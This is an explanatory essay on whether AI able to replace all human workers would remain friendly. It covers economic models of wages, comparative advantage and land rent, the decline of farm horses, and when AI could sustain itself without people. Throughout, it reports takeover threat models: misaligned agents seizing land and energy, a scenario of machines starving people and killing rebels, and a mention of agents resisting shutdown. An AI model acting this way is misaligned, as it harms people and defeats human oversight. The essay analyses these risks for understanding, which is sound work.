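# AI that can replace all human workers, and whether it would stay friendly

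## Why might an AI that can replace every worker become a threat?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which used to need a human mind, such as translating a contract or writing a program. For decades each system did one narrow job. The systems that companies sell today handle many kinds of work, and many developers say they aim to surpass people at every mental task. If they succeed, people might lose their jobs and income, or machines that capable might harm people and nobody would be able to stop them. Researchers usually treat these risks as separate subjects. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by over 100 experts, covers loss of control and the labour market in separate chapters. But a fairly simple argument connects the two risks. A machine that can do everything people do no longer depends on them,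 and it may also be strong enough to overpower them.

Full automation means that machines can do every job people do, at least as well. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, define it in economic terms, as AI programs that let machines outperform people at every economically valuable task without human help. The more common term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), whose definitions vary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, uses it for systems that perform at human level across all cognitive domains. Such a system could run a law firm without being able to fix plumbing, so full automation also needs robots, perhaps billions of them. That is why Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at the AI company Anthropic, expects full automation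 to come later than AGI. In IBTimes UK's *'Human Employment Will Go Away'*, Lin forecasts broadly superhuman AI around the end of 2027 and the end of human employment some time after that.

AI can already help with far more work than it is used for. NDTV's *All Humans Will Become Unemployable* cites a study by Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, who found that language models could in theory assist with 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while actual use at work covered 33%. Assisting with a task is easier than replacing the worker. The larger figure is still more relevant to the question of danger, because an AI can have hacking skills even if it has never been used for that work.

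An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of its own actions. For example, a program given the task of raising a shop's profits is an agent if it orders stock, changes prices and writes to suppliers until profits rise. Its "goal" is the outcome its behaviour steers towards, and the word implies no feelings. A system is misaligned if its goals differ from what its makers, or people in general, want. This can happen without malice. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had rewarded getting the coin and going to that spot equally, and the agent had learned the wrong goal.

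*Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) uses "Friendly AI" for machines whose goals include human values. Here, a friendly AI leaves people safe and provided for even when it gains nothing by doing so. A hostile AI harms people or takes what they need in pursuit of a goal, even if it doesn't hate them. An AI that leaves people alone only because it depends on their work is neither friendly nor hostile, and the argument is about what happens when that dependence ends.

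### The argument

Picture an AI agent, or a great many copies of one, at the level of full automation.

1. It does not need people. Machine labour can run the power stations and chip factories, so harming people costs it no work that it cannot replace.
2. It uses things that people also need. Computers and robots take energy, land and minerals, and the Earth has a limited amount of each.
3. It has the skills to win a dispute. The jobs it can do include soldier, hacker and military strategist.
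4. Its goals may not favour people. Nothing in the ability to do a job guarantees concern for the person who used to do it.

If all four hold, the agent has something to gain by taking what people have, the means to take it, and no reason to hold back. The first three also get stronger as the agent becomes more capable, hence the claim that greater capability brings greater danger. Muehlhauser and Bostrom reach much the same conclusion without relying on a premise about jobs. They argue that an AI with almost any final goal would seek the resources people live on, and that people would be no better able to bargain with it than chimpanzees are with humans.

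### How each step can fail

The link between jobs and danger begins with dependence, and Growiec and colleagues supply a formula that makes it precise. They combine human and machine thinking into one total, S:

$$S=\left(\beta H^{\omega}+(1-\beta)A^{\omega}\right)^{1/\omega}$$

Suppose an economy's total mental work combines human work, H, and AI work, A, where β is the weight on human work and ω sets how easily one can replace the other. When ω is below zero, AI is a tool and human work is essential. When ω is between zero and one, people are dispensable. For example, suppose human and AI work have equal weight, and there is one unit of human work and 99 units of AI work. If ω is −1, the total is 1.98, and it drops to zero if the people disappear. If ω is 1, the total is 50, and it drops only to 49.5 without people. An agent that harmed people would therefore wreck the production it relied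 on if ω were −1, but would lose only 1% of it if ω were 1.

Full automation removes one restraint on AI, its dependence on people, but doesn't give it a motive to harm them. A shopkeeper who wins the lottery no longer needs to be polite to customers, but has no new reason to rob them. Growiec and colleagues also treat the two separately. In their basic scenario of full automation, income goes to whoever owns the machines, which is very unequal but peaceful. Conflict with AI enters only in further scenarios, where the systems control their own earnings and accumulate property. The restraint may also last after machines can do every job, because a more productive party can still gain from trading with a less productive one, and AI that matches every worker may still be unable to keep its own machinery going alone.

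Competition for resources does supply a motive for conflict. Growiec and colleagues note that two economies on one finite planet, one human and one run by AI, may come to fight over energy, land or minerals, unless the AI economy operates entirely in space. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story in which such competition kills nearly everyone, although nobody sets out to kill. Robots with legal rights take over almost all work from about 2030 and also become the main customers. Solar panels then earn more than crops on the same land, so food runs short, most people starve, and machines kill those who rebel.

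The story is invented and shows only that the sequence is coherent. One weakness is that farmland has owners, and a family that would starve without its field is unlikely to sell. Critch and Tsimerman avoid this problem because, in their account, people lose their political and economic power before the food runs out, so much of the harm comes from a change in who makes the rules. If the rules still protected people, the overlap in resources could remain ordinary competition. The step also assumes that an AI with some unrelated goal would seek land or energy. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals call for the same means, addresses why it would.

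In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI of this kind could kill, enslave or contain all of humanity if something pointed it at that goal. He leaves for later the question of why anything would. But matching human soldiers would not be enough by itself to win a war. The outcome would also depend on the numbers on each side and on who held the weapons when the dispute began, and people might have other AI systems on their side. Bengio and colleagues add that the danger depends on how critical the infrastructure a system touches is, what channels it can act through, and which actions it has permission to take. An AI with access to cloud computing has ways to cause harm that a customer service chatbot lacks.

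Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) repeats a February judgement that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. It lists what would have to improve before they did, including long-term planning and the ability to resist shutdown. It also mentions recent cases of agents acting on their own in harmful ways, which make the February judgement less certain.

The remaining step concerns the AI's goals. Muehlhauser and Bostrom treat intelligence and motivation as independent, so a machine could combine any level of intelligence with any goals. A brilliant machine could therefore be kind or cruel, though people tend to hear only the warning that it may not be kind. Grown children often look after their parents even though they no longer depend on them, could easily overpower them, and stand to inherit the house. An AI with suitable goals could likewise satisfy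 every other step in the argument and harm nobody.

An AGI that is friendly to its controllers could still threaten everyone else. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that an AGI whose goals match those of its controllers would have no reason of its own to disempower humanity, but would serve those controllers even if their aims were malicious.

Nobody knows how likely the whole chain is. Axios collected estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, puts it at 99.99%, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts it at 10–20%, and Yann LeCun calls it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Some of these people mean extinction, while others mean collapse or loss of control. Hinton calls all such numbers wild guesses.

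### Too limited to threaten, too limited to replace

The formula also implies a drawback to keeping people essential. Suppose a government prevents AI from threatening anyone by allowing it only as a tool that people must operate. People remain essential, so the restraint stays in place. But with ω at −1, doubling the AI work from 99 units to 198 raises the total only from 1.98 to 1.99, because the amount of human thinking limits it. Growiec and colleagues find a similar limit when AI fully automates some essential tasks but cannot do others. Output rises a good deal until the tasks that need people become the bottleneck.

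An AI that can replace every worker may also be able to threaten everyone, so limiting it enough to make it harmless may leave it unable to do every job. Excluding dangerous jobs does not obviously help, because ordinary jobs use many of the same skills. Someone who can maintain a bank's software knows a lot about breaking into it, and much of a general's work is logistics.

An AI can be limited because it lacks a skill, because it has the skill but no access to anything it could damage, or because it has both but no goal that would lead it to do damage. Only the first kind of limit plainly rules out replacing everyone. Bengio and colleagues note that keeping AI out of critical systems may reduce its benefits, while letting it in widely may raise the risk if safeguards fail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* attributes the danger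 of economic upheaval from rapid automation to AI as an increasingly capable tool, and the irreversible danger only to systems that stop being passive tools. A harmless AI might therefore displace very many workers without being able to replace them all.

### Are job loss and extinction one issue?

If AI replaced almost all human work, people might have very little control over the resources that keep them alive. Jess Whittlestone makes this argument in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, partly defending a mistake that people online had laughed at. At a US Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a warning by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman intelligence might be the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind.

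Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, reduces the case for extinction to three claims in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (Grace, 2026): people will build AI that does everything better than they do, they will make it into agents that act independently, and they will fail to give those agents the right goals. If all three hold, more competent agents with other goals end up with the resources and the influence. This could happen through a violent takeover, but she considers that an exotic route. Competent people ordinarily get their way by earning salaries, investing, making alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics, and better agents could beat humans at all of these.

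Lost salaries are only the most visible part of the problem. Grace grants that if people lost only their jobs, the result would be an enormous and painful upheaval but probably not extinction. However, she finds it implausible that people could be unemployable and still do well at political strategy. She compares asking which outcome worries someone more to asking whether a driver wears a seatbelt to avoid going through the windscreen or to avoid dying.

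She allows that AI could cause unemployment without extinction if developers succeeded in making it care about people in the right way. It could also cause extinction without unemployment if an extremely competent system set out to exterminate everyone. In *Technological unemployment AI vs most important century AI*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky gives a reason to take the second case seriously. He argues that by the time AI can do everything that even low-skilled workers do, or before then, its wilder effects may already be the bigger concern, so mass unemployment may not come first as a warning.

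Grace's companion essay, *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, separates two changes: abundant mental labour from machines, and new agents with values of their own. Grace thinks the extra labour would be "actively great" by itself, and that neither change alone would probably threaten extinction. She worries that most of the labour will end up with the new agents.

A good objection to treating the two issues as one is that taking what people own is different from outcompeting them for work. Imagine a family with a field, and a neighbouring robot farm that grows grain at a tenth of the cost. Competition ruins the family's income from selling grain, but they can still eat their own, and they might do well by renting the field to the robots. They starve if somebody takes the field. That is closer to an invasion than to unemployment, and it needs a different remedy, since a basic income would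 not protect the family from an army.

The objection is right about the mechanism, but it applies best to people who own a field. Most people live mainly off their work. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, Growiec and colleagues cite US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. For someone with no property, losing all earning power is already a threat to life unless somebody else provides for them.

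A reader replying to *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* on the forum LessWrong argues that unemployment alone would not cause human extinction. Even if one person controlled every AI doing every job and cut everyone else off, that person and presumably their family would still eat. Another participant accepts the logic but doubts the assumption that the AI would still serve that person.

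The disagreement is over that premise. Ownership protects the family's field only while someone enforces it, and under full automation the police and the courts would probably run on AI too. If those systems are friendly, or at least obey a friendly government, total unemployment is a problem of distribution, which a state can solve with taxes and transfers. If they are not, the family loses the field whether or not anyone still has a job. Lin expects virtually everyone to end up on government welfare, and also puts the chance that AI eventually causes human extinction at 20%. The two forecasts are consistent, because the first assumes machines that let a government keep paying.

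## Would an AI that does every job better still gain from trading with people?

An AI that no longer needs human work might still profit from buying it, just as a surgeon who types quickly still pays a secretary. If so, the AI would have a reason to keep people employed, and therefore alive, even if it didn't care about them. The idea comes from the theory of international trade, and a simple example with two goods and a few hours of work is enough to show it.

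Suppose a robot can grow a basket of vegetables in one hour or sew a coat in one hour. Its neighbour, Ana, needs four hours for the basket and twelve for the coat. The robot gives Ana one coat in exchange for two baskets. Ana spends eight hours growing the vegetables instead of twelve sewing a coat, so she saves four hours. The robot spends one hour sewing instead of two growing vegetables, so it saves one.

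Both gain from the swap because Ana gives up more vegetables than the robot does to make a coat. She could grow three baskets in the time a coat takes her, while the robot could grow only one in the time a coat takes it. Economists call the value of the best other use of a resource its opportunity cost. Whoever gives up the least of other goods to make something has a comparative advantage in it. Ana has one in vegetables, although she grows them more slowly than the robot. David Ricardo, an English economist, set out the principle in 1817 using the example of cloth and wine. Trade helps only if the two sides' opportunity costs differ. If the robot took three hours to make a coat, it would be four times as fast as Ana at both jobs, each would give up three baskets to make a coat, and neither would gain from a swap.

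### Scarce compute and human jobs

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) applies the principle to a future in which AI beats people at every conceivable task. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that most people would still have well-paid jobs, many of them much like today's. The surgeon hires a secretary because the surgeon's time is limited. An AI can run many copies of itself, but each copy uses compute, the total amount of calculation that available chips can perform. The world has a limited amount of compute at any moment, and human brains don't use any of it.

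Smith's example is a doctor's appointment. With one unit of compute, an AI can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, the total is $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, the total is $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can earn elsewhere, which Smith takes to be much less than $200. So the human keeps the job despite producing a fifth as much value at it as the AI would.

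One reader objected that compute would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that abundance makes society richer and people will spend the new wealth, so the value of AI's best uses rises along with its supply. His answer holds only if very valuable uses for AI never run out. In his example, the human doctor stays in work as long as another unit of engineering is worth more than $800. If the best engineering projects are already done and the next one is worth $700, the AI should see the patient instead.

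Compute is scarce at present. In *Economic impact of AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models, while the world has more than three billion workers. But the same chips could run billions of agents on efficient open models, and the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year since 2023.

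*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith by the software engineer Steve Newman, points to losses that the doctor example leaves out. Most jobs use up something valuable besides the worker's time. Newman would not want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, and doubts that anyone would have a person drive a delivery van if AI drove more safely. Explaining a task to a person may also take longer than having an AI do it. These losses can outweigh what a worker produces, which never happens with Ana because her vegetables are as good as the robot's and she spoils nothing.

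Smith acknowledges a large caveat. Comparative advantage protects human jobs when the limit on AI is something that people don't use themselves, such as chips, but people do use energy. If energy were the only limit on compute, AI owners might bid its price so high that people could not afford fuel or food. Smith gives two precedents in which distant buyers outbid local people: farm businesses that take most of the Colorado River's water, and cash crops that may have worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s. He considers the danger limited because chip factories are getting more expensive to build and because most governments would step in. Newman replies that this is a different argument, which rests on politics, and that the economics no longer guarantees anyone a job.

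Smith opens his 2026 repost with the caveat that the real economic danger is AI using up the land and energy. He favours some legal limit on data centres.

### Restrepo's model

Smith's argument concerns one appointment at a time. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what happens to a whole economy as compute keeps growing. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic. In his model, people or compute can do any kind of work, and the two simply add up:

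$$X=L+\frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

X is the amount of one kind of work that gets done, L is the part people do, Q is the compute spent on it, and α is the compute needed to do one unit of human work. If it takes 5 units of compute to do an hour of human bookkeeping, then 3 human hours plus 20 units of compute produce 7 hours' worth of bookkeeping.

Restrepo then assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, which is his definition of AGI, and that the world's compute grows without limit. The first assumption covers physical work, with the energy robots need counted in Q, and work that seems to need a human touch. He gives the example of an AI therapist, which might make up in quantity for whatever it lacked by knowing a patient perfectly, never tiring and always being available. A finite α only makes automation possible, though, and automating some jobs may still be a poor use of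 compute.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must increase for an economy to keep growing, and his examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, science and national security. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while the rest of the economy grows, without its price soaring. This may include arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and, he suggests, the work of academic economists.

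Restrepo proves that compute ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it as well, while some supplementary work may remain entirely human. This is consistent with Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which, as Restrepo points out, never required both sides to specialise. If AI only sewed coats and people only grew vegetables, the supply of coats would grow with the supply of compute, but the supply of vegetables would stay at what people could grow. The economy would soon be short only of vegetables, so it makes sense to use some of the compute to grow them too. When one side is much larger, it makes both goods and sets the price at which they trade.

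If a thousand robots in Ana's town compete to sell both coats and vegetables, and a coat and a basket of vegetables each take a robot one hour to produce, a coat will trade for one basket. Ana does better than before, because four hours of gardening now gets her a coat. But the robots gain nothing from trading with her, since a robot spends an hour making the coat it trades for her basket and could have grown the basket itself in the same time. In a competitive market the small producer gets the gains from trade, so trade raises Ana's income but gives the robots little reason to care whether she stays.

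Once compute can do all the bottleneck work, the mathematics of the economy changes. Before AGI, compute and human skill multiply each other, so that either is nearly useless alone. Afterwards they add. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

$$Y=A\left(Q+\sum_s C_s H_s\right)$$

where Q is now all the compute in the economy, A is the output from one unit of it, H<sub>s</sub> is the number of people with skill s, and C<sub>s</sub> is the compute needed to replicate one of them at the most compute-hungry task they can do. An hour of human work is worth the compute it frees for other uses. This is the case that Growiec and colleagues describe by setting ω to one, and Restrepo's contribution is to show that an economy with AGI and enough chips would arrive there from almost any starting point.

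Each worker's wage is then A, the output of a unit of compute, times C<sub>s</sub>, the compute needed to replicate the worker. If a unit of compute produces $10 a day and replicating a carpenter takes 20 units, a carpenter earns $200 a day. An economy with 1,000 units of compute and 50 carpenters produces $20,000 a day, and the carpenters earn half of it. If compute grows to 99,000 units, output rises to $1 million a day. The carpenters still earn $200 each, but their share falls to 1%. People who do supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than A times C<sub>s</sub>, because otherwise it would be worth automating their work.

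Better software would not necessarily cut the carpenters' pay. If every task in the economy needed half as much compute, C<sub>s</sub> would halve, but each unit of compute would produce twice as much, so A would double and the wage would stay at $200. The wage for a skill falls only if the compute it needs falls faster than the compute other work needs. This is comparative advantage again, and it is the strongest part of the argument that jobs would survive.

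Restrepo puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion brains would come to between 8 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁷. He puts all the world's computers at about 10²¹, based on a 2023 estimate, and cites a possible long-run total of 10⁵⁴. In his model, labour's share of income can be no larger than the human share of all computation. That share would be more than 99.99% with computers at 10²¹, and between about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ and 8 × 10⁻²⁷ with computers at 10⁵⁴.

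| World compute (operations a second) | Human share if a brain does 10¹⁶ | Human share if a brain does 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 10²⁶ | 44% | 99% |
| 10²⁸ | 0.8% | 44% |
| 10⁵⁴ | about 10⁻²⁶% | about 10⁻²⁴% |

The first row describes a world with far too few chips to automate everything, since 10²¹ operations a second would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The human share falls to half after that amount doubles 16 to 23 times. It could fall sooner, because doing a bookkeeper's work may take much less computation than replicating a whole brain.

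### Why average wages might rise, and what the proof leaves out

Labour's share of income can fall to zero while wages rise, and Restrepo argues that average wages would end higher than before AGI. If ten workers who each earned $100 a day before AGI withdrew into a zone without it and recreated the old economy, they would produce $1,000 a day. The rest of the economy would lose the output it had been paying them for. A competitive economy already produces as much as possible, so the move cannot raise total output. The ten must therefore have been earning at least $1,000 a day between them before they left.

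The proof covers total wages, so an individual worker can still lose. Restrepo describes a bad transition for people whose skills are scarce because AI cannot yet supply them. They earn a premium that vanishes as soon as software can do their last remaining task. Wages adjust more smoothly if AI is limited by the supply of chips rather than the quality of the software.

He also starts from an economy with no compute. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) accept in *Discussion*, a published response to the chapter, that workers would be better off under complete automation than under none, but they find it unclear whether workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They cite evidence that wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job. They also doubt that AI can replace people everywhere, since people don't watch sport, for example,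 to see a task done efficiently.

Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do. It estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. The 13-fold annual fall that Epoch AI measured is much faster, but it applies to maths, science and games, which don't require installing cameras.

The weakest point in the proof is land. The workers in the zone need fields and electricity, and Restrepo grants that wages could fall because workers would have to compete with the AGI economy for both. He adds that total income from wages and land would still rise because people own the land as well as their labour, but this holds as long as they keep owning the land.

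### Horses

Even where trade continues, the theory doesn't imply that the weaker party earns enough to live on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, makes this objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He accepts that trade can benefit both sides. In his example, two countries make hot dogs and buns, and trade cuts the stronger country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the weaker one's from 50 to 45. But he writes that the calculation assumes everyone's labour "just ontologically goes on existing", whatever it costs to keep the worker alive. That assumption failed for horses when their work was no longer worth their upkeep.

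*Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares a horse with a tractor on a farm. In a day, the horse can plough one acre or haul five ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while the tractor can plough five acres or haul fifty ton-miles. For each acre ploughed, the horse gives up five ton-miles of haulage and the tractor gives up ten, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer with three acres to plough should give one to the horse, which frees the tractor to haul ten more ton-miles. If haulage pays ten cents a ton-mile, the horse earns a dollar a day. If its food and care cost $1.20 a day, the farmer is better off without it.

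The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 (Olmstead and Rhode 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*) and had fallen below 3.4 million by 1958 (Csorba 1959, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*). England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and under 2 million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark writes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2006) that there was always a wage at which all the horses could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for their feed, let alone for breeding new ones.

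Keeping horses took land. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a farm horse ate the produce of about three acres a year, and that feeding all the country's horses and mules took 93 million acres of cropland in 1915. By 1960 it took 5 million, and farmers had turned the rest over to growing food and fibre for people. Csorba found that only 6% of the animals that disappeared from farms in 1940 were slaughtered for pet food and other animal feed, but the share rose to 49% in 1956. Many others died and nobody replaced them.

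*Learning more from horse employment history* points out that inventions before 1900 had increased the work available for horses. A horse could pull 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, yet canals did not put horses out of work, because cheap transport led people to ship far more. Railways ended the long-distance coach but created a great deal of local haulage, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Someone in 1900 could easily have expected horses to stay in work, but then came an engine that could replace a horse at nearly everything.

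People are better placed than horses because they can learn new jobs, own property, vote and refuse a bad deal. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people and AI are far from perfect substitutes, so they can specialise and trade, which would raise human productivity. Clark, writing in 2006, credited the survival of unskilled work to dexterity and social skill, which machines lacked, but warned that cheaper computing might one day remove those advantages. Under full automation, those advantages would be gone by definition. Horses have also survived in a smaller role. Olmstead and Rhode report that the United States had about 5.3 million in 1999, and hardly any of them were used for ploughing.

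### Wages below subsistence

Whether a human wage could fall below the cost of food depends mainly on land and energy. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, sets out the argument with a standard formula for output:

$$Y=A\,L^{a}K^{b}W^{c},\qquad a+b+c=1$$

Here L is labour, K is machinery and buildings, W is land, and A is the level of technology. (This A differs from Restrepo's.) AGI adds to labour because its work is interchangeable with human work. It can also build more machinery, but it cannot make more land. If labour and machinery both grow x-fold while land and technology stay the same, the wage falls by a factor of x<sup>c</sup>.

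For example, if a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, and AI increases labour and machinery a thousandfold, output rises about 500-fold but the wage halves. Most people in rich countries could probably survive on half their wage if rents stayed the same, but the rent on an acre also rises about 500-fold. A worker who rents the land that grows their food could then afford only a thousandth as much land as before, and would starve unless food could be grown on far less land.

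Better technology might prevent this fall in wages. If A doubled, the wage in the example would return to its starting level, and Matthew Barnett thinks AI may well speed up invention enough to keep wages high for many years. He doesn't expect this to last, because invention must eventually slow down while land remains scarce. Growth of even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He puts the chance that human wages crash below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, and says these figures are guesses.

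When all workers are human, wages have a floor, because if pay drops too low, people die, labour becomes scarce, and pay recovers. Once AI can do the same work, the floor is the cost of running the AI, which may be much less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett therefore thinks that comparative advantage gives people no protection against very low wages, even though there is always a job for someone willing to work for almost nothing.

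In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economist Philip Trammell examines which conditions this result needs. He responds to the common worry that no one would hire a person if a robot could do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. He argues that a kilowatt-hour that can do that much becomes very valuable, so the owner of the power plant gets rich without the worker losing anything. Wages fall reliably only if AI is a close enough substitute for people and adding workers makes each one less productive, as it does when land is fixed. He also describes a second way for wages to fall, even without a shortage of land. Investors may stop buying tools that help people work and buy robots instead, leaving workers worse equipped than before. He is fairly unworried about the first route in the near future, because natural resources account for a small share of income today. Barnett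 replies that he and Trammell largely agree about the conditions but differ on how likely they are.

People with low wages need not be poor if they have other income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse but most people to become vastly better off, because they would live on investments, rent and welfare payments. The essay comes from Mechanize, a company whose stated goal is to achieve full automation as soon as possible. It compares this future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. But Qatari citizens control the state that pays those pensions, and the comparison assumes that people would keep the same control over an economy that ran without them.

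### Trading with a worker or taking the worker's land

The theory of comparative advantage shows that Ana and the robot are both better off swapping baskets for coats than each making both, but it doesn't show that the robot gains more by trading with Ana than by taking what she has. Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans arriving in the Americas. They could have grown richer by trading peacefully with the people living there, but those people's labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than their land.

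Suppose Ana owns an acre, and the robot next door would take it if that were profitable. The original swap saved the robot one hour a day, which is worth $10 to it. Covered in solar panels, the acre would bring in $80 a day, and Ana would rent it out for $50 a day.

If the robot rents the acre and goes on trading, it makes $80 − $50 + $10 = $40 a day. If it seizes the acre, Ana can no longer support herself, the trade ends, and the robot makes $80 minus whatever the seizure costs it in fighting, punishment and lost business with others. Seizing pays if that cost comes to less than $40 a day. In general, taking beats dealing when

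$$R>G+C$$

where R is the rent the robot would otherwise pay, G is its gain from trading with the owner, and C is the cost of taking. Smith's and Restrepo's arguments are about Ana's wage, which can be quite respectable while G is tiny.

Greater capability affects R, G and C. In the calculation above, a thousandfold increase in machines and AI workers raised the rent on land 500-fold, which raised R. Ana can grow only two baskets a day however good the robots become, so G cannot rise by much, and it falls to zero where many robots compete. C depends on courts, police, other people and other AI systems, and a stronger AI may be able to evade or defeat them. An AI with legal rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts, might have more to lose by breaking the law, which would raise C. A friendly AI would not take the land even if C were zero.

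There is also reason to expect restraint from other agents. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) argues that it is "broadly wrong" to suppose that the strong have no use for the weak and would rather steal than negotiate. Theft usually has drawbacks, since owners resist and neighbours notice. Ants are also an odd comparison because nobody can explain a bargain to an ant, whereas an AI could discuss terms with people in any language.

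The example also treats Ana's work as replaceable. Suppose instead that she is the only technician who can repair the power plant, and that every robot in town would stop within a month without her. G would then be worth everything the robots produce, far more than the AI could gain by replacing her with an acre of solar panels.

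## When could AI systems keep going without people?

The robots in the last example had good reason to keep Ana alive, because only she could repair their power plant. Real AI systems depend on many more people. Most of their advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan that employ thousands of specialists, and people run and repair the power stations that supply their electricity.

In a January 2026 post, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, proposed a milestone for when AI systems would no longer depend on people. She calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if, together with the chips, robots and industry behind it, it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. She proposed the milestone because people interpret terms like AGI so differently that some already say AGI has arrived.

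AI that can do every job may still not be self-sufficient, because putting machines to work takes money, permits and time. For example, people might go on running power stations for years after AI becomes able to run them. If a plague killed everyone during those years, the AI would have the skills to repair the grid but might have too few robots, though Cotra allows that it might find a creative solution.

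Self-sufficient AI would not have to do every job. Machines don't need hairdressers or primary schools, so AI could become self-sufficient while many people still earned a living cutting hair and teaching.

Cotra expects the AI industry to put new abilities to use within a couple of years, because it faces little regulation and is already trying to automate its own research. She likes that her definition depends on this, because anyone who expects a much longer delay disagrees with her about something important.

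She also chose the milestone because of its link to human extinction. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. This would restrain only an AI that needed to survive to achieve its goals and correctly judged that it depended on people.

### What self-sufficiency demands

AI systems would first have to keep the power on. Robots would have to maintain the power stations, the grid and the buildings that house the chips, and replace each part as it wore out. Cotra compares this work to the way a living body constantly repairs itself.

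The AI population would also have to grow. At first it could do this by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. When those savings ran out, it would need more chips. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, and etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, which print patterns using light. They would also have to build new buildings and power plants. Over longer periods, the AI would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, cope with the heat and pollution from its own factories, and protect the grid from geomagnetic storms caused by the Sun. Cotra thinks this would take scientific knowledge well beyond what people have today.

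The robots wear out too, which sets a minimum standard for how long they must last. Suppose that building one robot takes L days of robot work, counting its share of the mining and chipmaking, and that a robot works for T days before it is scrap. The share of all robots that must be busy making replacements is then

$$\frac{L}{T}$$

If building a robot takes 200 days of robot labor and each robot lasts ten years, about 5% of the robots must work on replacements to keep the population steady. If each lasts one year, the share is 55%, which leaves fewer than half to do everything else. If each lasts 100 days, replacing them all would take twice as many robots as exist, so the population dies out however large it was at the start.

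### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (June 2026), Cotra debated when AI could become self-sufficient with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, and in January she wrote that it might happen within five. Lee's median estimate is fifty years. He sees an under 10% chance that it happens within twenty years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never does.

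Much of Lee's scepticism comes from reporting on simpler robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where a company called Starship was delivering lunch with small wheeled robots that travelled at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed likely to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that maintenance costs and thin profits on each delivery held them back, rather than any missing invention.

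Lee thinks that no humanoid robot yet has a body close to a person's. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply the right force to pick up something fragile without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, added that engineers may not have sensors that can record what a hand feels, so there would be no data to train a robot on. But she also gave the usual reply that robots may not need to copy the hand, just as self-driving cars make up for the weaknesses of their cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

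Cotra suspects that today's humanoids are of little use mainly because the AI controlling them is poor, which was also the main obstacle for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful very quickly. Lee partly agrees, saying that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most tasks, though people might first have to fit machines around the world with bigger knobs.

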